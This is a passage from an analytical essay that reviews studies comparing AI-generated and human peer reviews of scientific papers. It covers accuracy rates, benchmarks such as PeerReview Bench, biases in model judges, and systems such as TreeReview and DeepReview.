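In another item, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The scientist marked this criticism incorrect and pointed to the lines in the paper that describe the correction. Scientists rated significance only for criticisms they considered correct, so the significance scores below exclude items like this one.

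### GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer

After rating the items, the scientists chose the best and worst human review of each paper. The table shows averages over the papers.

| | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
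| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more significant. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 percentage points. Chance could explain the smaller leads of Claude and Gemini. All three clearly did better than the worst human reviewer.

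The models' error rates of 14% to 18% are within the range for human reviewers. The best human reviewers were wrong in about 8% of their items and the worst in about 21%. Ryu and colleagues found a similar share of misinformed weaknesses in ICLR reviews written mostly by people.

The scientists knew which reviews came from a model. The format may also have raised the models' grades for evidence, because the prompt required the models to support each claim with quotations and to comment on each quotation in five to seven sentences. Human reviewers usually wrote a single paragraph.

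The best human reviewers had a lower pass rate than GPT-5.2 but made about twice as many good criticisms, with 544 items passing all three ratings compared with GPT-5.2's 259. They also made many more weak ones. The difference in good criticisms may explain why the scientists considered GPT-5.2's review as a whole at least as good as the best human one for only 48.6% of the papers. The figures for Claude and Gemini were 32.1% and 30.3%.

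### The same targets but different criticisms

Kim and colleagues also compared the problems the reviewers raised. Two items share a target if they concern the same part of a paper. They make the same criticism if they also find the same fault with it. If one reviewer of the hospital paper says that the 85% accuracy lacks a margin of error, and another says that it means little without the percentage of patients who came back, their items share a target but make different criticisms.

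GPT-5.4 matched items across reviewers. Its judgments agreed with people's on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and Kim and colleagues corrected the results for its errors. The table shows the share of a human reviewer's items that other reviewers also raised.

| Compared with | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| One other human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One model | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| All three models | 83.0% | 46.3% |

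The models commented on most of the passages that people criticised, but often identified a different problem. An author who received three AI reviews instead of three human ones would miss about half of the human criticisms.

The models did better on the human criticisms that had passed all three ratings. Together they raised 59.2% of these, which suggests that they have some ability to identify what matters. About 26% of the models' items matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these unmatched items, 48.1% passed all three ratings, compared with 54.8% of the matched ones.

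The models' criticisms overlapped much more than those of human reviewers, as they also do in reviews of ICLR papers. Pairs of items from different models made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs from different human reviewers. For example, all three models objected to a chemistry paper's comparison between a program trained on 133 molecular structures and another trained on 133,500.

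Short lists explain part of this gap. If two models each listed 4.2 items and shared about a quarter of them, as two human reviewers do, they would have about 1.1 criticisms in common among 17.6 possible pairs, or 6%. The models' actual match rate is more than three times as high, so they are more alike than human reviewers even after accounting for list length. Replacing one human reviewer with a model would reduce variety only a little, since just 5.1% of human–model pairs matched, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot.

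### Sixteen recurring weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about specific weaknesses of the AI reviews into 16 types.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Does not know what the field accepts as normal | 54 |
| Too harsh, out of scope or unrealistic | 46 |
| Says something is missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeats the other AI reviews | 28 |
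| Vague, wordy or without a clear recommendation | 24 |
| Trivial | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Cites evidence that appeared after the preprint | 9 |
| Exaggerates small mismatches between code and text | 9 |
| Criticises a limitation the authors already admit | 6 |
| Misreads a figure or caption | 6 |
| Misquotes the paper or invents a quotation | 5 |
| Overlooks supplementary material | 3 |
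| Ignores earlier work that the authors cite | 2 |
| Misreads a table | 1 |
| Cannot analyse figures | 1 |

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect items to limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents, and inflating minor issues. But their detailed analysis shows that when a criticism reflected limited knowledge of conventions or inflated a minor issue, the scientists often accepted the facts behind it and objected only to how serious the model made them sound.

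Scientists most often complained that the language models lacked field knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised ecologists for projecting species losses of up to 89% from models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist grading this criticism replied that 36% is impressive in ecology. GPT-5.2 criticised particle physicists at CERN for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat their analysis, but CERN keeps that material internally and nobody in the field expects it in a paper.

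These replies don't always settle the matter, since a reviewer who doesn't share a field's habits may sometimes notice the bad ones. The ecologists' figures went as low as 5%, and a field's usual standard may be too low for such a dramatic projection. One scientist conceded that a practice Gemini had criticised was "Unfortunately, still common" in physics, and another doubted that machine learning researchers still care much about statistical rigour.

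Errors about missing content are easier to judge. Gemini wrote that a paper about a powerful MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate heading. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to memory, because an agent that has read many files summarises the earlier ones and loses details. The missing heading seems a likelier cause here.

One of the complaints about harshness concerned a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders that used brain data from healthy people to explain abnormalities in patients. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the disorders may alter the features the data describe. The scientist who graded this criticism agreed with it, but called it non-constructive because the authors could not realistically fix the problem.

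That objection is sensible if a review is meant to help authors revise. For an editor deciding whether to publish, a flaw that nobody can fix may matter more than one that is easy to fix. The significance rating is ambiguous in the same way, since it is based on whether a criticism would help improve the paper. No small revision would fix the hospital paper's main flaw, so a scientist using this scale might rate a criticism of that flaw no higher than a request for a missing table. The models' high significance scores are therefore only indirect evidence that they make high-level criticisms.

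The comments support the complaint about poor prioritisation more directly. Of the 260 comments, 131 fall under the five types, out of 16, that concern criticisms that were too harsh, too trivial or otherwise out of proportion, while only 52 fall under the five types about misreading or misquoting the paper. One scientist complained that about 70% of Claude's review of the MRI paper concerned safety, although the paper was mainly about engineering. The same scientist praised Gemini's review for identifying the biggest problems, so the weakness does not affect every model equally.

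The table includes only comments about AI reviews, so it can't show whether human reviewers share the 16 weaknesses. Kim and colleagues say human reviewers don't share them, but some of the comments mention a human reviewer who had made a similar mistake.

Another 132 comments described specific strengths. The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the code (28). Only seven comments praised a model for seeing the big picture. One was about a study of deaths from heat and cold during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gemini wrote that people who survived COVID-19 may have been less vulnerable, so the study could have overestimated the deaths from temperature. The scientist called this one of the most insightful criticisms in all the reviews.

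### PeerReview Bench and its model judge

Scientists cannot spend 469 hours on every new model, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers. A model judge applies the same three ratings to each item. Precision is the share of a model's items that pass all three. Recall is the share of good human criticisms, as rated by the scientists, that the model also raises. The F1 score combines the two. The table shows seven of the twelve models tested, each limited to five items.

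| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

None of the three newer versions scored higher than its predecessor. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among the twelve, so these results provide little evidence of how well they would perform.

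The precision scores are probably too high. Scientists passed 60.0% of GPT-5.2's items on all three ratings, while 88.9% passed on the benchmark. The figure rose from 53.1% to 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 50.2% to 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark may use newly generated reviews, but that could hardly explain such large and uneven differences. The judge seems to be more lenient than the scientists, and more lenient towards some models than others.

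Kim and colleagues tested three models as possible judges on 908 items that two scientists had also rated. On significance, the models agreed with each other on 85% to 89% of the items but with the scientists on only 54% to 65%. The models therefore apply a similar standard of significance, which differs from the scientists'. GPT-5.4 also accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, 10 of them written by models. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to accept criticisms written in precise technical language even when the claims were wrong.

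Like other comparisons with human reviews, recall is limited because the reviewers may have missed important problems. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark based on 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, tries to reduce the effect of these omissions by skipping any category of criticism that a paper's human reviews don't address. PeerReview Bench excludes only human criticisms that the scientists rated poorly.

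Kim and colleagues also turned their review system into a free tool for authors, the CMU Paper Reviewer. It suggests an edit for each criticism, lets authors argue back, and accounts for limitations they have already stated when it rates severity. The version that uses GPT-5.4 has a precision of 95.5% and writes 7.4 items per paper, while the version that uses Claude Opus 4.7 has a precision of 71.5% and writes 4.7 items. The tool's project page, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, combines the first version's precision with the second version's item count. It compares the 95.5% with 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview.

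### Did the five-item limit do the prioritising?

Authors at AAAI-26 complained about nitpicking, yet the scientists rated the models' correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewers. The instructions may account for much of this difference. The five-item limit, which Kim and colleagues call a stricter bar for the models, could just as well have helped them. A human reviewer who reports five serious problems and five typos can have a pass rate of at most 50%. Deleting the typos could raise it to 100% without improving the reviewer's judgement, and the prompt told the models to leave such points out.

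The prompt had asked the models for only significant criticisms, but about a third of their correct criticisms were not significant. Scientists gave the top significance score to 68% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms, 65% of Claude's and 66% of Gemini's, compared with 53% for the best human reviewers.

Two scientists rating the same item gave it the same level of significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. Cohen's kappa for significance was 0.31, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Averages over hundreds of items can still show a difference between reviewers, but a single rating is weak evidence that a model got its priorities wrong.

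Kim and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's limit from five items to 15, which should have let in weaker criticisms if the lower limit had forced the models to choose well. GPT-5.4 then wrote an average of 7.4 items instead of 3.6. Its precision stayed about the same, at 95.5%, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. So the lower limit had mainly kept out criticisms that a lenient judge considered good.

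A comparison between two tools depends less on that judge, because recall uses the scientists' ratings of the human criticisms. With Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview wrote 18.6 comments per paper and raised 41.0% of the good human criticisms. The CMU Paper Reviewer, using the same model but limited to five comments, wrote 4.7 and raised 39.0%. Although the tools also differ in how they read a paper, the 14 extra comments per paper added almost nothing that the human reviewers had considered important. When a prompt asks for a short, ranked list, the model can apparently write far fewer comments and still raise nearly as many of the good human criticisms.

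## AI reviews compared with those of paid experts

Journals rarely pay their reviewers, who often work in a hurry, so a model that writes better reviews than they do may not beat a careful expert. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) instead used reviews by well-paid experts. GPT-5.5 compared these with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 and never preferred the human review. Three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons.

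This is good evidence that Claude can give authors thorough and mostly accurate advice, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which problems determine a paper's value.

### How the experts and Claude reviewed the papers

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university researchers feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose reviewers from other institutions, and rapidPeer tells reviewers that good work may lead to another paid assignment. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave them 124 papers and 134 reviews, since ten papers had two reviews each. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

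A rapidPeer reviewer has a different job from a journal reviewer. The service asks reviewers to write at least one and a half to two pages of comments on the whole paper to help the author revise it. It tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard.

Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written for the model and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. According to 新浪网's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the tuned prompt instructed Claude to look for earlier research that the authors had missed, work out which problems the whole paper depended on, and begin with the two or three most important.

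### Win rates by area

GPT-5.5 first identified which of seven areas applied to each paper, so a paper without figures would not be judged on figures. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored them from 0 to 10. Because a judge may favour whichever review it reads first, GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

In the tuned condition, the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and GPT-5.5's choice in the other two depended on the order of the reviews. In the matched condition, the AI review won all 134, according to 凤凰网's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026). The table shows the tuned results by area, as 新浪网 reports them.

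| Area | Share of comparisons won by the AI review |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 100% |
| Methods | 100% |
| Sources | 100% |
| Figures and tables | 99% |
| Theory and idea | 92% |
| Framing | 92% |
| Communication | 92% |

Claude's lead was slightly smaller on theory and framing, the areas closest to high-level criticism. But it also won 92% on communication, so this is at most slight evidence of the usual weakness.

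The overall scores averaged 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the human reviewers. The gap was largest for sources (9.55 compared with 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 compared with 2.95). Many human reviews did not mention the figures, perhaps because the reviewers overlooked them or found nothing wrong with them. Because this area was scored for every paper with figures, a reviewer who rightly said nothing would probably score lower than one who suggested a larger font. The scores therefore partly measure how many aspects of a paper a review covers. That is reasonable for a service that asks for comprehensive reviews, but a reviewer who concentrated on one fatal problem would score badly.

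The result for sources fits the idea that models criticise novelty poorly because they lack the earlier literature. Without web access, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. The tuned prompt may have contributed to the improvement, because it told Claude to search for missing work. To judge novelty, a reviewer who finds a relevant paper must still decide whether it makes the new one redundant.

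### False statements about the papers

A judge that reads only the reviews can't tell whether they describe the paper correctly. King and Worthington therefore split the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews into single claims, hid who had written them, and had a model compare each claim with the manuscript. The model marked a claim wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that the paper had no robustness tests when Section 5 contained them.

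| | Human reviews | Claude's matched reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 956 | 1,039 |
| Wrong claims | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The model seems to have been reliable at this task. According to 新浪网, people rechecked 90 of its decisions and agreed with 87. In the other three, it had wrongly marked a claim by Claude as false. The researchers also inserted 258 statements whose meaning they had reversed by changing a few words, and the model detected all of them, though real misreadings may be subtler.

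Claude's citations were accurate too. In the tuned condition, all 651 works it cited with a standard identifier existed. Of 100 citations whose relevance the researchers could assess, 99 supported Claude's point.

These results look better for the model than those from the *Nature*-family papers, where the best human reviewers made fewer incorrect criticisms than any of the three models. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than those models, but the two studies also counted different things. The scientists who graded the *Nature*-family reviews could use their knowledge of the field to reject a criticism. King and Worthington counted only contradictions with the text as errors, and claims that the model could not verify stayed in the total, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). A review that described every number in the hospital paper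 correctly could therefore have an error rate of zero, even if it never mentioned that the paper's conclusion does not follow.

### Whether a model can judge the contest

Li objects to using one model to judge another because, as Baumann and colleagues argue, models think alike. King and Worthington took some precautions. They chose a judge from a different company, and they tested several ways in which the comparison might have been unfair to the human reviewers. 新浪网 reports these results:

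- **Length.** In the 44 pairs where the two reviews were similarly long, the AI review won every time.
- **Style.** Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in the style of an AI review while keeping their points the same. None of them won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87.
- **Weak human reviews.** The researchers took the top 40% of the human reviews and selected the 28 pairs in which the two reviews were closest. The human reviews still won none.
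- **Memory.** Claude might have seen the published versions of older papers during training. Without web access, its reviews averaged 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026.
- **Choice of models.** Claude and GPT each served as reviewer and as judge in a further 416 comparisons. The AI reviews won more than 90% of the time with either judge.

The style test makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 just preferred Claude's writing style. The two models may still favor the same criticisms, since the rewritten reviews kept the human reviewers' criticisms. Other model judges have agreed with each other about the significance of a criticism much more often than with scientists. Swapping the roles of Claude and GPT can't solve this problem, because both might have the same preferences.

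Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious because effects in research are rarely so clear. But a win rate measures how often one side wins, not by how much. If every AI review were only slightly better than the human one, a perfectly accurate judge would still produce a rate of 100%. Erz's more serious objection is that a language model generated the seven areas and nobody compared them with a list made by people. If models tend to choose areas in which models do well, the results by area will favour Claude. This objection applies less to the editors' result because they made a single overall choice.

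The choice of papers also limits how far the results apply. King and Worthington describe the papers as ranging from statistical analyses to purely qualitative studies, but Erz points out that almost all of them were quantitative. The study therefore provides little evidence about reviews of work such as history or ethnography, where the reviewer has to judge an interpretation.

### High grades for long and generic reviews

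Model judges may also give high grades to any fluent, detailed review, whoever wrote it, even if it is generic or has little basis in the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* tested for this by combining a model judge with other measures. The judge, GPT-5, received the full paper and one review at a time. It rated each review on understanding of the paper, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and gave it an overall grade.

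Generated reviews could get high overall grades despite generic criticism, weak evidence and excessive praise. GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, while human reviews averaged 454. A single GPT-5 review covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the other reviewers. Most of this lead came from GPT-5 listing more weaknesses. When the researchers compared equal numbers of weaknesses, GPT-5 was roughly level with a human reviewer.

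In King and Worthington's length test, by contrast, the AI reviews won all 44 pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, but the measures also differ. Scoring by overlap with human reviews can undervalue a generated review, while a model judge may overvalue it, so the truth could easily lie between the two results.

In the ICLR comparison, human reviewers scored accepted papers an average of 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL averaged about 7.9 overall and hardly distinguished between the two groups. Llama 4 averaged 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones. Its scores had almost no connection with the conference's decisions, but a reader could not tell that from a single review, even one with detailed reasons.

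King and Worthington cite this study as one reason for checking the reviews' claims. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a later test in which GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript along with the two reviews. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Its preference therefore did not depend on judging the reviews without the paper, but the judge was still a model.

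### Editors who had not read the papers

The study's main human evidence comes from the three former editors, who each compared the same kind of anonymous review pairs for ten randomly chosen papers. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they did not know one review in each pair came from a model. This is an advantage over the AAAI-26 survey, where respondents knew which reviews came from a model.

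The editors' choices are strong evidence that Claude's reviews look better to experienced readers. But the editors saw only the reviews. Li argues that they could not truly evaluate the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or reviewer does. Erz adds that the editors probably did not specialise in the papers' subjects.

In the hospital example, the objection that the program predicts the wrong thing would probably strike an editor as strong. But the editor could not tell from the reviews alone whether the authors had already answered it, or whether a confident paragraph about missing blood tests concerned 5 patients or 2,000. Judging reviews this way favours clear writing and specific detail, which current models produce easily.

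The editors agreed that the AI reviews were usually better, but they hardly agreed on which human reviews were the exceptions. They agreed with each other in 80% of cases, while two people who each chose the AI review 87% of the time at random would agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%. 新浪网 emphasizes that the editors agreed more often with GPT-5.5, in 87% of cases, but this figure adds no new information. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review nearly every time, so agreeing with it just meant choosing the AI review, which the editors did in 26 of 30 cases.

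Specialists who had access to the papers were less impressed by AI reviews. The scientists who graded reviews of *Nature*-family papers considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for just under half of the papers. Their standard was higher, since they compared the AI review with the best of several human reviews, and the model they assessed was older. Even so, their result is far enough from the editors' 87% that somebody should repeat King and Worthington's comparison with judges who have read the papers.

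### Advice for authors and decisions for editors

Even a perfect judge could not have determined from these reviews whether Claude recognises a paper that should not be published, because the human reviewers were told to leave that question aside, as was Claude in the matched condition. Turner similarly distinguishes improving a paper from deciding whether to publish it. On that reading, the results support a larger role for AI in improving papers, while an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes.

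The tuned prompt asked Claude to begin with the two or three most important problems, but no expert checked whether the problems Claude put first were the most important. Claude's matched reviews also won every pair without that instruction, so the instruction was apparently not necessary to win.

An author can benefit from a review's suggestions even if its verdict is wrong. Turner recounts how Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper that he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier. An editor deciding whether to accept the paper, however, needs to know whether the two extra studies are essential.

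How much a minor criticism burdens authors also depends on the setting. Authors who use rapidPeer can ignore a comment they find trivial. At most journals, they have to answer every point, and Li describes a paper for which a model raised more than 30 points. Li objects mainly to AI reviews that authors must answer, and less to optional feedback. He also points out that no study has tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary journal's review process. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading Claude's reviews.

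Turner describes one proposal for how journals might use AI reviews. The journal publishes an official reviewing prompt, which authors use to revise their paper. They then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, generated from a secret prompt, and calls in human reviewers for hard cases.

This would probably catch many errors before submission. But the editor would need to recognise the hard cases, and a long, competent review that misses the main flaw could make a hard case look easy. Baumann and colleagues found that automatic rewriting raised papers' scores, so authors might also learn to get higher scores without improving the research. The secret prompt would offer some protection against this, though less if both prompts were used with the same model.

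### Why journal studies disagree

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, both from 2026, that had opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, some written by humans and others by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The editors, who did not know which were which, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

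Li cites a third, by Lemberger and colleagues, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clearness and politeness.

The BMJ Group, which publishes *BMJ Open* and other medical journals, is running a larger study. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results for five submissions to *The BMJ*. Each submission had two human reviews and five generated ones, one each from GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An experienced editor rated all 35 reviews using an established questionnaire with eight questions, each scored on a five-point scale. The models scored clearly higher than the human reviewers on three of the questions.

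| | Generated reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Five papers and one editor are too few to support firm conclusions. The 25 generated reviews also provide less information than 25 independent reviews would, because models tend to write similar reviews of the same paper. Alahdab and colleagues plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals, add a second editor and ask the authors for their opinions.

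Better models can explain only part of the difference between these studies. The BMJ Group study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and they still did better than the human reviewers on those three questions. ChatGPT did worse than human reviewers at another journal from the same publisher, in a comparison of how detailed and varied their points were.

What the studies measure seems to matter at least as much. The models did well on clarity, politeness, constructiveness and comments on presentation. The human reviewers' lowest rating in the table was for comments on writing, tables and figures, and the rapidPeer experts also scored poorly on figures. People seem to say little about these matters even when paid to be comprehensive. Human reviewers did better on the variety of substantive points, which fits other evidence that models tend to repeat each other's criticisms and some of their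 own stock questions.

It is harder to say how much the results depend on who judges the reviews. Editors preferred the AI reviews in the rapidPeer and cardiology studies and in the preliminary BMJ results. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not consider AI reviews better, but the evidence for this is thin. Authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study support his conclusion, while authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. As Li acknowledges, authors may favour the review that asks them to do less work, so their preferences do not necessarily reflect quality alone.

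## Question trees and models trained on human reviews

Most of the reviewers discussed so far were general-purpose models with a prompt. Researchers have tried two other ways to build a more critical reviewer. Some break a review into many small questions, so that the model has to examine details it would otherwise skip. Others train a model on human-written reviews. Both methods have beaten simple prompts, but mostly on measures that do not show whether the criticism was correct and important.

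### How TreeReview builds a review

The AAAI-26 system took every paper through the same stages. *TreeReview* describes a system of the same name that generates different questions for each paper:

1. A model receives only the title, abstract and table of contents. It splits the task of reviewing the paper into up to five broad questions, each of those into up to four narrower ones, and each of those into up to three. It stops early when a question is already specific enough.
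2. The system cuts the paper into passages of about 1,000 tokens. For each question at the bottom of the tree, it selects the three most relevant passages, and the model answers from those alone, citing evidence.
3. The model then works upwards. For each broader question, it reads the answers to the questions below and decides whether they are sufficient. If they are, it combines them into one answer. If not, it asks up to two follow-up questions and waits for their answers.
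4. At the top, the model receives the whole paper and the answers to the main questions, and writes the review.

A full tree has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 questions at the bottom, before any follow-ups. In tests, the model added follow-ups to 38.54% of the questions above the bottom level, an average of 25.6 extra questions per paper.

Three passages make up only about a sixth of an average paper in the test. An answer may therefore report that something is missing when it is in another section, and only the last step can correct this. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) also points out that one branch can't use what another has found. In the invented hospital paper, one branch could confirm that the program predicts readmission, and another could confirm that the authors want to use it to decide who stays longer. Neither would show that the recommendation doesn't follow from the result.

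### One branch worked through

One of the test papers introduces TabLEye, a method that turns the data in a table into small images so that a model trained on photographs can classify them. The questions in this branch are invented, but the details of the paper come from the published example:

- **Broad question:** Is the method sound?
- **Narrower question:** Does the paper justify turning tables into images?
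- **Bottom question:** How does the method decide where each feature goes in the image? The answer is that it measures the distance between features and places similar ones close together.
- **Follow-up:** That answer explains how the method works but not why it should. The model therefore asks what evidence supports this arrangement for tables that mix very different kinds of data. The paper offers only a hypothesis.

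TreeReview's comment was that the authors had not justified this core assumption, especially for such mixed tables. Human reviewers had raised a similar doubt. This criticism is high-level because more detail about the method will not help if the assumption is wrong.

The full review listed this problem first among nine weaknesses. Its nine questions were less impressive. All of them contain the words "Can you provide", and each repeats one of the weaknesses. The answers to a few could change the evaluation, but most of the questions request missing material.

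### Results and cost

*TreeReview* reports tests on 80 papers from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023. Every method in the table below used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers merged the human reviewers' major comments on each paper into one list, leaving out minor points such as grammar. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the generated comments with that list and counted a match only if the generated comment was at least as specific as the human one.

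| Method | Generated comments that matched a human one | Major human comments matched |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt asking for weaknesses | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| The outline prompt from Liang and colleagues | 22.7% | 10.8% |
| TreeReview without the tree | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| TreeReview without follow-ups | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| TreeReview | 32.1% | 21.7% |
| MARG | 13.4% | 24.0% |

MARG has several copies of a model read different parts of the paper and exchange messages. It matched slightly more of the human comments than TreeReview did, but far more of its own comments matched no human comment.

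The question tree helped, although it still missed nearly four fifths of the major human comments. The follow-ups raised coverage by only 2.1 percentage points. With about 9.5 major comments per paper, that is about one more comment for every five papers. The follow-ups had a larger effect on the share of generated comments that matched a human one.

TreeReview used about 459,000 tokens per paper, 80% fewer than MARG but probably still around 20 times as many as a simple prompt. With a simple prompt, the model reads the paper once, which takes about 19,000 tokens for an average paper, plus the instructions and the review.

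Five experienced reviewers also compared the outputs for 20 papers without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred TreeReview's full reviews to those from a single prompt with guidelines and examples about 66% of the time. They preferred its lists of comments to those from MARG 57.5% of the time, a lead that could be chance with so few papers. Accuracy was one of the criteria for the lists but not for the full reviews, and nobody graded individual criticisms. The best evidence that TreeReview finds important problems is therefore a model's judgment of how much its comments overlap with major human ones.

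### What makes a critical question useful

None of these tests measures the quality of the questions themselves. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) measures it for everyday arguments. It collects 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions labelled by journalists and fact-checkers.

A question counts as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. A valid question that is unlikely to do so is unhelpful. A question is invalid if, for example, it relies on faulty reasoning, would fit any text or only tests reading comprehension. Suppose someone argues that you don't need sunscreen today because a Dr Smith says it is unnecessary in May. "Is Dr Smith an expert in skin care?" is useful, because the argument fails if the answer is no. "Which month did Dr Smith mention?" is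 invalid.

This definition is slightly weaker than that of a probing question, because an answer can defeat one argument in a paper without changing the overall verdict.

Eleven models each wrote three questions per passage for 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of useful questions, 56.65% averaged over three automatic scoring methods, and a small DeepSeek model had the lowest, 41.79%. These scores are probably too low, because a question that matched none of the labelled ones counted as not useful. The researchers had also chosen test passages with an unusually even mix of good and bad questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

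Half of the questions from the two Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates. Claude also repeatedly asked what evidence supported a claim, but it was better at choosing which claim to question. A stock phrase therefore doesn't prove that a question is poor.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tried having models label the questions directly. Agreement with the human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, barely above chance. Models did much better when they only had to match a new question with one that people had already labelled. Praise from a model judge from that period is very weak evidence that the questions in a review are useful.

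### Questions that only the authors can answer

TreeReview answers its follow-up questions from the paper. The questions can make the system read more carefully, but they can't produce information that the paper lacks. If the hospital paper omits the share of patients who came back, TreeReview can at best report that the number is missing. The authors could supply it, and the whole evaluation may depend on it.

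A question for the paper is therefore good if the paper can answer it, while a question for the authors is good only if the paper can't answer it and the reply could change the evaluation. A system could filter questions for the authors by first treating each one as a question for the paper and searching the text for an answer.

Fang and colleagues' ProReviewer system comes close to this. As it reads a paper, it keeps a log of questions and marks each as open, partially answered or resolved. It keeps a separate list of questions for the authors, and any still open in the log at the end are natural candidates for that list.

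Neither TreeReview's tests nor the critical-question benchmark included a reply from an author. OpenReview publishes authors' responses to their reviewers, so researchers could show a model the response to its question and check whether the model changed its evaluation for a good reason.

### DeepReview and its reasoning stages

Human reviews contain a reviewer's conclusions but rarely the steps that led to them. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, had other models write the missing steps for 13,378 ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025:

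1. For novelty, a model writes three research questions about the paper. A search finds about 60 related papers, and another model writes a report based on the ten most relevant.
2. For the review itself, Qwen2.5-72B rewrites the human reviews. It uses the authors' replies to turn criticisms into concrete technical suggestions.
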